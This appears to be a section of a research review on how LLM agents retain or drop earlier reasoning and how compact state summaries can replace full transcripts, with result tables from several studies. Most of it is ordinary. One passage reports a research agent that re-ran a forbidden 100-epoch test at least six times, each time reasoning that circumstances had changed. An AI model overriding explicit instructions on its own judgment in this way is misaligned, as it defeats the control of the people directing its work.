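The 21 remaining errors by Qwen3-8B resemble the end of the beta.log example. In each, the file had been toggled earlier, and the agent concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In eleven, it wrote that the file had been toggled "again". The researchers then labelled each announcement with the command it followed and added a sentence saying that every announcement was a separate event. In a new comparison, the labels cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. They did not clearly help the agent without reasoning, and they changed little for Qwen3.5-9B.

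Old values can mislead a model even without a note. Qwen3-8B answered direct questions about whether a file was locked, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.99 when the last written value was still current. When toggles had reversed that value, it scored 0.28, which means it tended to give the old value. Its own reasoning raised the lower score to 0.77.

### Which text changes the action

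An agent that reasons has more text and computing time before it acts. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Mouseli and Moayedi inserted different text just before the command in 400 saved prompts per model.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violations | Qwen3.5-9B, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 in 43 attempts | 21 in 52 |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 in 58 | 21 in 53 |
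| Reasoning from another episode | 23 in 28 | 10 in 25 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 in 101 | 20 in 128 |
| The model's own reasoning about this history | 3 in 52 | 2 in 46 |

The dots did not help, so extra tokens alone can't explain the benefit. Reasoning from another episode did not help consistently. It was fluent and on topic but described a different state of the files.

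The correct table lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule, but the agent made more attempts, so the number of violations did not fall. Qwen3-8B checked a file's status 18 times with the table and 155 times without it, and it often moved a file that the table listed as locked. Giving the agent the current state was not enough to make it apply the rule. The agent did no reasoning of its own in this test, so the result doesn't show how well it would use such a table while reasoning.

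The researchers also swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file started out locked. When the locked history kept its original reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. When it was given the reasoning from the unlocked history instead, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file in the unlocked history itself. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the same swap. In these cases, the models followed the written reasoning over the facts in the rest of the prompt.

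When the file had been toggled once since the start, swapping the reasoning still affected Qwen3-8B's actions. The model moved the currently locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with swapped reasoning, compared with 4 with its own. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 12 of 303 pairs with swapped reasoning and 7 with its own, so its actions depended much less on the swapped text in this case.

In a finer test, the researchers changed only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in explicit statements about the file. Only one pair showed a change in whether the agent moved the file. In one case, the edited reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded that the agent should not touch it, and the agent followed the conclusion. A developer who corrects a false fact in an agent's reasoning, as Yao and colleagues did in their household game, may therefore also have to correct the plan based on it.

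### Other tasks, other models

Mouseli and Moayedi tested two small open models from one developer on one artificial task. They also kept the event history complete, so the experiment tests whether agents fail to use information they have, not what happens when a controller removes it. If a controller cleared old observations, an earlier thought could be the only record of a fact.

Wisznia and colleagues tested retention on two more familiar tasks. They ran each agent up to a fixed point and continued from there twice, once with all earlier reasoning and once without it. Actions and observations stayed in the prompt both times. One task was a version of HotpotQA with hidden page titles, and the other was ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science tasks.

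| Model | HotpotQA correct, thoughts kept | Thoughts removed | ScienceWorld solved, thoughts kept | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47 of 122 | 30 | 17 of 126 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 of 165 | 42 | 16 of 103 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39 of 88 | 19 | 19 of 119 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 7 of 52 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41 of 195 | 23 | 3 of 88 | 20 |

All four models tested on HotpotQA did worse without their earlier thoughts in the prompt, and a second run with Qwen3-8B showed a similar drop. A likely reason is that an earlier thought states what one search established, such as the name of a bridge's designer, and the next search builds on it. The search results were still in the prompt, so the models could in principle have worked out the same facts again. These results cover only the longer runs, because many agents finished before the point where the researchers split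 the run.

On ScienceWorld, keeping earlier thoughts in the prompt made no clear difference for the Qwen3 models, and gpt-oss-20b solved far more tasks without them. The researchers used a custom format for gpt-oss-20b's history, which may partly explain its result. Old thoughts can also keep an agent in a loop. In one ScienceWorld run, the hosted model Qwen3.7-Plus could see its earlier reasoning and wrote the same 371-token thought twice, including a plan to try moving a cup to the sewer.

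#### Removing thoughts between user turns

Li and colleagues tested the providers' default setup, in which the model keeps its thoughts during the current tool loop but loses those from earlier user turns. They used tool-calling tasks with two to eight user turns each and ran every condition with three random seeds.

| Model | Success with earlier thoughts (%) | Success without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
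| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Model size doesn't explain the effect, since the three models with 32 billion parameters lost between 0 and 51 points. Without its earlier thoughts, Baichuan-M2-32B succeeded in only 3 of 573 sessions. In one session, it made a single call and stopped. The prompt still contained every action and result, so the failures may come more from a history format the model wasn't trained on than from forgotten facts, but the study doesn't test this.

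For the Qwen3 models, retention made little difference in this test. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) instead reports gains of about 3–5% for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark. Li and colleagues' interval for Qwen3-8B runs from a 3.2-point loss with retention to a 2.2-point gain, so the effect on this model is small in both papers.

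Without its earlier thoughts in the prompt, an agent can repeat work even if its success rate stays the same. Qwen3-8B finished one task both ways, but needed 6 tool calls with its earlier thoughts and 410 without them. On another task, it needed only one extra call without them.

Because models differ so much, Li and colleagues suggest that developers run 200 tasks with earlier thoughts and 200 without before deciding what to keep. The margin of error would be almost 10 points either way, so the test would detect a collapse like Baichuan's but could easily miss a 5-point loss.

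### What a retained thought costs

Removing thoughts shortens the prompt but doesn't always save computation. A thought that stays in the prompt adds a little work for every later token. But removing it invalidates the cache for the text after it, as dropping old steps does, so the server has to process that text again.

Wisznia and colleagues worked out when the two costs are equal. Suppose a thought of r tokens comes after h tokens of history and before a command of m tokens. Let c be the basic cost of processing a token and β the cost of attending to one earlier token. Keeping the thought while the model processes L more tokens costs βrL. Removing it costs

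cm + β(hm + m(m + 1)/2)

because the server has to process the command again. The costs are equal at

L* = (m / r) × (c/β + h + (m + 1)/2)

and keeping the thought is cheaper until then. For Qwen3.6-27B, c/β is about 124,000. With 20,000 tokens of history, a 2,000-token thought before a 7-token answer is cheaper to keep for only about 500 more tokens. If a 4,000-token command follows the same thought, keeping it is cheaper for about 290,000.

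This assumes that the server can reuse its computation for text the model wrote. If it can reuse only the computation for earlier prompts, keeping a thought always takes more computation for the same later text. The agent may also write more when it can't see its earlier thoughts, as Qwen3-8B did in the file task. In the recorded ScienceWorld runs with that model, removing thoughts took 1.74 times as many operations as keeping them when the server could reuse all its earlier computation, and 0.34 times as many when it could reuse none. Operation counts don't convert directly into time or a provider's prices.

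## What can replace a transcript that keeps growing?

A short summary of the current state can replace an agent's transcript if it holds everything from the history that a later action needs. MemSearcher, Jabbarvaziri's "stateful" agent and a set of learned programs work from such a summary. They did about as well as agents with the full history, or better, and usually read much less text at each step. StateAct also has the model write its state at every step, but it keeps the whole transcript, so its results don't show that the state alone would be enough.

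### What the summary has to preserve

An agent of this kind starts with an empty state and updates it after every step. The new state sₜ depends only on the old state, the last action and the new observation:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The update rule φ can be a call to a language model or an ordinary program. If the rule leaves out a fact at step 5, the agent no longer has that fact at step 6 unless it looks it up again. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that summarising can never increase what the agent knows about its task.

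In theory, a summary can replace the full transcript. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner et al., 2025) cites a 1965 result from control theory showing that an agent can choose the best action without looking at the history if it knows the exact probability of every possible state of its environment. Tasks described in ordinary language rarely allow these probabilities to be calculated exactly, so a written summary can only approximate them.

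*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* compares a strict and a loose way to test a summary. The strict test requires the agent to choose each action with nearly the same probabilities from the summary as from the full history. Let dₜ be the average gap between the two sets of probabilities at step t, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and let J be the share of tasks solved. Over T steps,

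J(full history) − J(summary) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

With a gap of 0.01 at each of 40 steps, success could fall by up to 40 points, so the strict test guarantees little unless the match is almost perfect. The researchers therefore require only that the agent succeed at least 90% as often with the summary:

J(summary) ≥ 0.9 × J(full history)

This is easier to measure and allows the agent to solve a task in a different way. But a summary can pass even if it has lost a fact that none of the test tasks needed.

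#### A lost reason for failure

A summary can be correct and still omit something important. In an example from Jabbarvaziri, an agent has spent 25 rounds trying to speed up a piece of code. Its summary lists the best time so far (4.275 milliseconds, from round 6), the last five times, some strategies, and a failure in round 7, when the code's output was missing keys.

If the controller dropped the line about round 7, the recorded best result would still be correct, but the model could propose the same broken code again in round 26. Even with that line, the summary includes the error but not the code that caused it, so once round 7 is no longer among the recent messages, the model has no record of which approach to avoid.

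Recording the reason doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent whose instructions were not to test training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) again because it caused overfitting. The agent still tested it at least six times across several runs, each time reasoning that circumstances had changed.

The recorded reason can also be wrong. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had failed a puzzle about moving bolts between holes wrote 24 summaries of what went wrong. All 24 blamed faulty moves or missing observations, and none identified the real cause, running out of free holes. Giving agents these summaries had no clear effect on whether they completed the puzzle on the next attempt.

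### Restating the goal and state at every step

*StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, first posted in October 2024) has a ReAct agent restate the goal and describe its current state before each thought and action. In ALFWorld, the state includes where the agent is and what it is carrying. The model learns this format from ReAct's worked examples, to which Rozanov and Rei added goals and states.

With GPT-3.5, StateAct solved 77.0% of the ALFWorld games, while ReAct solved 63.7%. StateAct also took fewer steps, averaging 19.1 compared with ReAct's 31.5, so a full test cost about the same despite the longer prompt. Rozanov and Rei then tested combinations of the parts on five open models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives average scores out of 100. TextCraft is a text game about crafting items.

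| What the agent writes | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 51 | 19 | 27 |
| Thought and action (ReAct) | 58 | 26 | 23 |
| State and action | 51 | 31 | 22 |
| State, thought and action | 58 | 18 | 34 |
| Goal, thought and action | 65 | 18 | 30 |
| Goal, state, thought and action (StateAct) | 66 | 28 | 31 |

In ALFWorld, nearly all the gain came from repeating the goal. Adding only the state to ReAct made no difference there, although it helped in TextCraft. In WebShop, the best agent wrote its state but no thoughts.

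Much of the average gain in ALFWorld also comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 10 with ReAct and 46 with StateAct. The other four models averaged about 70 with ReAct and 71 with StateAct.

Rozanov and Rei checked the written states against a program that tracked the game using the agent's accepted commands, and found that the states were right 88% of the time. An agent that had only these states would therefore often start a step from a wrong one, but StateAct also keeps the original observations in its prompt. GPT-3.5's score fell from 77.0% to 58.5% when it had to write the same items as JSON, a structured data format.

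### Training a model to rewrite its memory

*MemSearcher* (Yuan, Lou et al., 2025) removes the transcript completely. At each turn, its search agent receives only the user's question and a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. The agent writes a thought and issues a search. When the result arrives, the agent writes a new memory that combines the old one with anything useful in the result, and the controller discards everything else. The context stays below 4,000 tokens no matter how many searches the agent makes.

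One of their example questions is which form of Latin people used in the time of Rotrude's father. A search returns a passage on her father, Charlemagne, that gives his titles and his dates of birth and death. The new memory keeps his name and the title of Holy Roman Emperor but drops the dates. This does no harm, because the agent's next search, for the Latin of Charlemagne's era, finds "Medieval Latin". If the only useful article had been organised by century, the agent would have had to look up the dates again.

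Without training, models are bad at updating a memory that replaces the transcript. Yuan and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, using a reward based mainly on how closely the final answer matched the reference. The model made five attempts at each question, and the training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the five. It used that comparison to reinforce or discourage every turn of the attempt, including the memory updates, so nobody had to label which facts the model should have kept.

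The table gives the average percentage of exact answers on seven sets of questions, one of which is HotpotQA.

| Model size (parameters) | MemSearcher, untrained | MemSearcher, trained | Best rival that keeps the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 14.4 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| 7 billion | 25.8 | 48.9 | 43.6 |
| 14 billion | 27.7 | 51.7 | 48.3 (32 billion) |

The trained agents beat ReAct-style rivals of the same size or larger by 3.3 to 5.3 points. But other teams built the rivals and trained them with their own methods, so the memory may not be the only reason for the gap. Yuan and colleagues did not report results for a version of their own agent that had the same training but kept its full history.

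How much memory an agent needs depends on the questions. On Bamboogle, a set of fairly simple two-step questions, 256 tokens were enough. On the harder MuSiQue questions, accuracy rose steadily as the memory limit increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens.

### Keeping the state in the controller

In Jabbarvaziri (June 2026), the controller does most of the record-keeping and stores every result in a data structure outside the prompt. The model receives only the latest messages, some strategy notes, and a summary of the best and most recent results. Each call to the model is still stateless, so "stateful" refers to the program around it.

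The comparison agent is a version of "autoresearch", a loop published by Andrej Karpathy in which a model repeatedly edits and tests code. Unlike a plain ReAct agent, it sends all past results in one new message each time. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Tokens, full history | Tokens, stored state | Quality, full history | Quality, stored state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a classifier, 15 steps | 24,465 | 2,492 | 0.764 | 0.779 |
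| Speeding up code, 40 steps | about 1,275,000 | about 627,000 | 1.87 times as fast | 1.91 times as fast |

Quality in the tuning task is the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Jabbarvaziri treats the quality differences in both tasks as noise. The agent with the stored state used about a tenth of the tokens in the tuning task and half in the coding task, where the controller had to include the current best code in every prompt. But tuning took it 373 seconds instead of 116.

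The tenfold saving may be too high. The stored-state agent's reported input is only 88 tokens per tuning step. Each past result added about 85 tokens to the full-history prompt, so five recent results alone should have taken more than 400. The estimate may therefore leave out text that the model received. The coding figure of about 15,000 input tokens per step is more plausible.

Jabbarvaziri measured cost and the quality of the final result, but not whether the agent could recall old facts, which the tasks may hardly have required. In the printed coding example, the agent found its best version in round 6 and hadn't beaten it by round 25, so a summary that kept only that version would have done just as well. A test of recall would need a fact from an early round that becomes important only after it is no longer in the summary or the recent messages.

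### Learning what to carry forward

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* uses a search procedure to find the update rule φ, which is a Python program. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna in a ReAct loop, stays fixed. A language model proposes changes to a program or combines two programs, and the agent plays training games using the state that the resulting program produces instead of its history.

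If the agent does too badly, another language model call compares its failed games with full-history games and looks for information that the program lost. The first model then gets up to three attempts to repair the program. Among programs that pass the 90% test, the search favours those with smaller states.

The researchers found a separate program for each of six ALFWorld task types and four ScienceWorld task types. They tested the programs on 254 other games, three times each. They also tested an agent that saw only its most recent steps, cut to roughly the same length as the learned state.

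| Task type | Full history (%) | Learned state (%) | Recent steps only (%) | Input saved by learned state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 99.3 | 95.7 | 70.2 | 71 |
| Examine under a lamp | 98.2 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 17 |
| Clean and place | 69.6 | 73.2 | 70.3 | 53 |
| Heat and place | 77.8 | 85.2 | 60.5 | 69 |
| Cool and place | 74.5 | 72.5 | 60.8 | 70 |
| Place two objects | 92.0 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 7 |
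| Lifespans | 86.1 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 48 |
| Forces | 63.9 | 69.4 | 69.4 | −5 |
| Classification | 43.8 | 45.8 | 41.7 | 57 |
| Genetics | 69.4 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 38 |
| All games | 80.2 | 81.9 | 71.9 | – |

Overall, the learned state did about as well as the full history (a difference of 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 5.3). It did 10 points better than keeping a similar length of recent steps, so choosing what to keep mattered on these tasks, especially when the agent had to remember where it had already searched. Simple rules can still be competitive elsewhere. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) argues that hiding old observations while keeping all thoughts and actions is as efficient as having a model summarise the history.

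For two task types, forces and placing two objects, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps. The forces games last at most 40 steps, so this setting keeps the full history. The full-history agent scored 42%, 92% and 58% in its three tests on these games. Differences on a single ScienceWorld task type, with 12 to 16 games each, therefore mean little.

The researchers tested which entries mattered by hiding parts of the state from the agent while the program kept updating them. Hiding the agent's progress lowered success by 36.1 points on average, and hiding where it had searched lowered it by 29.1. Hiding the goal made no difference because the prompt already contained it. In the cleaning games, hiding which objects were clean cut success from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. The agent never mentioned this entry in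 its reasoning, so reading its thoughts would not have shown that the agent needed it.

The ten searches for programs used 5,948 trial games, plus 17.7 million tokens to propose and diagnose the programs. The program for placing an object saves about 200 tokens per step, so an agent would need about 10,000 steps to save as many tokens as the models used to write it, not counting the trial games. The method makes more sense for long tasks that an agent repeats often. In BabyAI, a navigation game of up to 576 steps, it reduced the average input from 3,967 tokens to 218 with no statistically significant change in success.

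A state that is enough for one model may not be enough for another. When Qwen-3.5-397B replaced Luna, the same ALFWorld programs did 1.5 points worse than the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. But success on the lamp task fell from 95% to 84%.

### What each design can lose, and who can correct it

| Design | What the agent can lose | What happens to a wrong entry | How a person can read and correct it |
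|---|---|---|---|
| StateAct | Nothing, until the transcript outgrows the context window | It stays in the prompt, along with the observations that contradict it | As plain text, which the model writes again at every step |
| MemSearcher | Anything the model leaves out or can't fit into 1,024 tokens | It stays until the model rewrites it, and the original search result is gone | As a short text that a person could edit between turns |
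| Jabbarvaziri's agent | Older results that are neither the best so far nor in a note | A wrong note can stay, but the controller still has the exact results | As named fields, with the full record to check them against |
| Learned programs | Anything the code does not extract, and all earlier thoughts | The same mistake can recur in every run until someone fixes the code | As named fields and 10 to 428 lines of code |

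None of the four studies tested whether people could find and correct a wrong entry. A clear advantage of the learned programs is that a person can see in advance what they will discard. The program for classification tasks, for example, keeps only the last six facts and ten milestones. With MemSearcher, a person can find out what the model dropped only by comparing the new memory with the old one and the search result.

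Lidayan and colleagues studied how errors spread when a model writes the summary. Their agents played games such as Wordle, in which a player guesses a secret word, and after every step they rewrote a description of what they knew. Success was up to 58% lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 17% lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025, when they had only this description instead of the full history. The models sometimes drew a wrong conclusion from a new clue or described something that hadn't happened, and carried the error into later steps. They often corrected it when a later clue contradicted it, but by then they had wasted guesses. With the full history, a model can notice the error earlier and work out the right answer from the original clues.

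Lidayan and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding the model directly for accurate descriptions. In a collaborative coding task, this cut the gap to the full-history agent from 21% to 8%. MemSearcher's training rewards only the final answer, so it can leave a wrong entry unpenalized if the answer is right.

Deleting a wrong entry once may not be enough. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* examines 35 failed runs of an agent whose history a model had summarised. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no observation to support them and 3 contradicted an observation. In one run, the user had asked the agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title.

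Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions and to-do items. Only about a fifth of these reappeared in the next summary, but the summarising model kept writing new ones. The researchers therefore had another model check every new summary and delete entries that had no source in an observation or the previous summary. This raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%.

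A controller can also protect important facts by storing them outside the summary. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), 106 of 108 summaries of a coding agent's work contained none of the ten tracked facts. In another version of the test, the controller stored the facts as notes and put them back into the context after every compaction. If a person corrected a note, the agent would receive the corrected version from then on.
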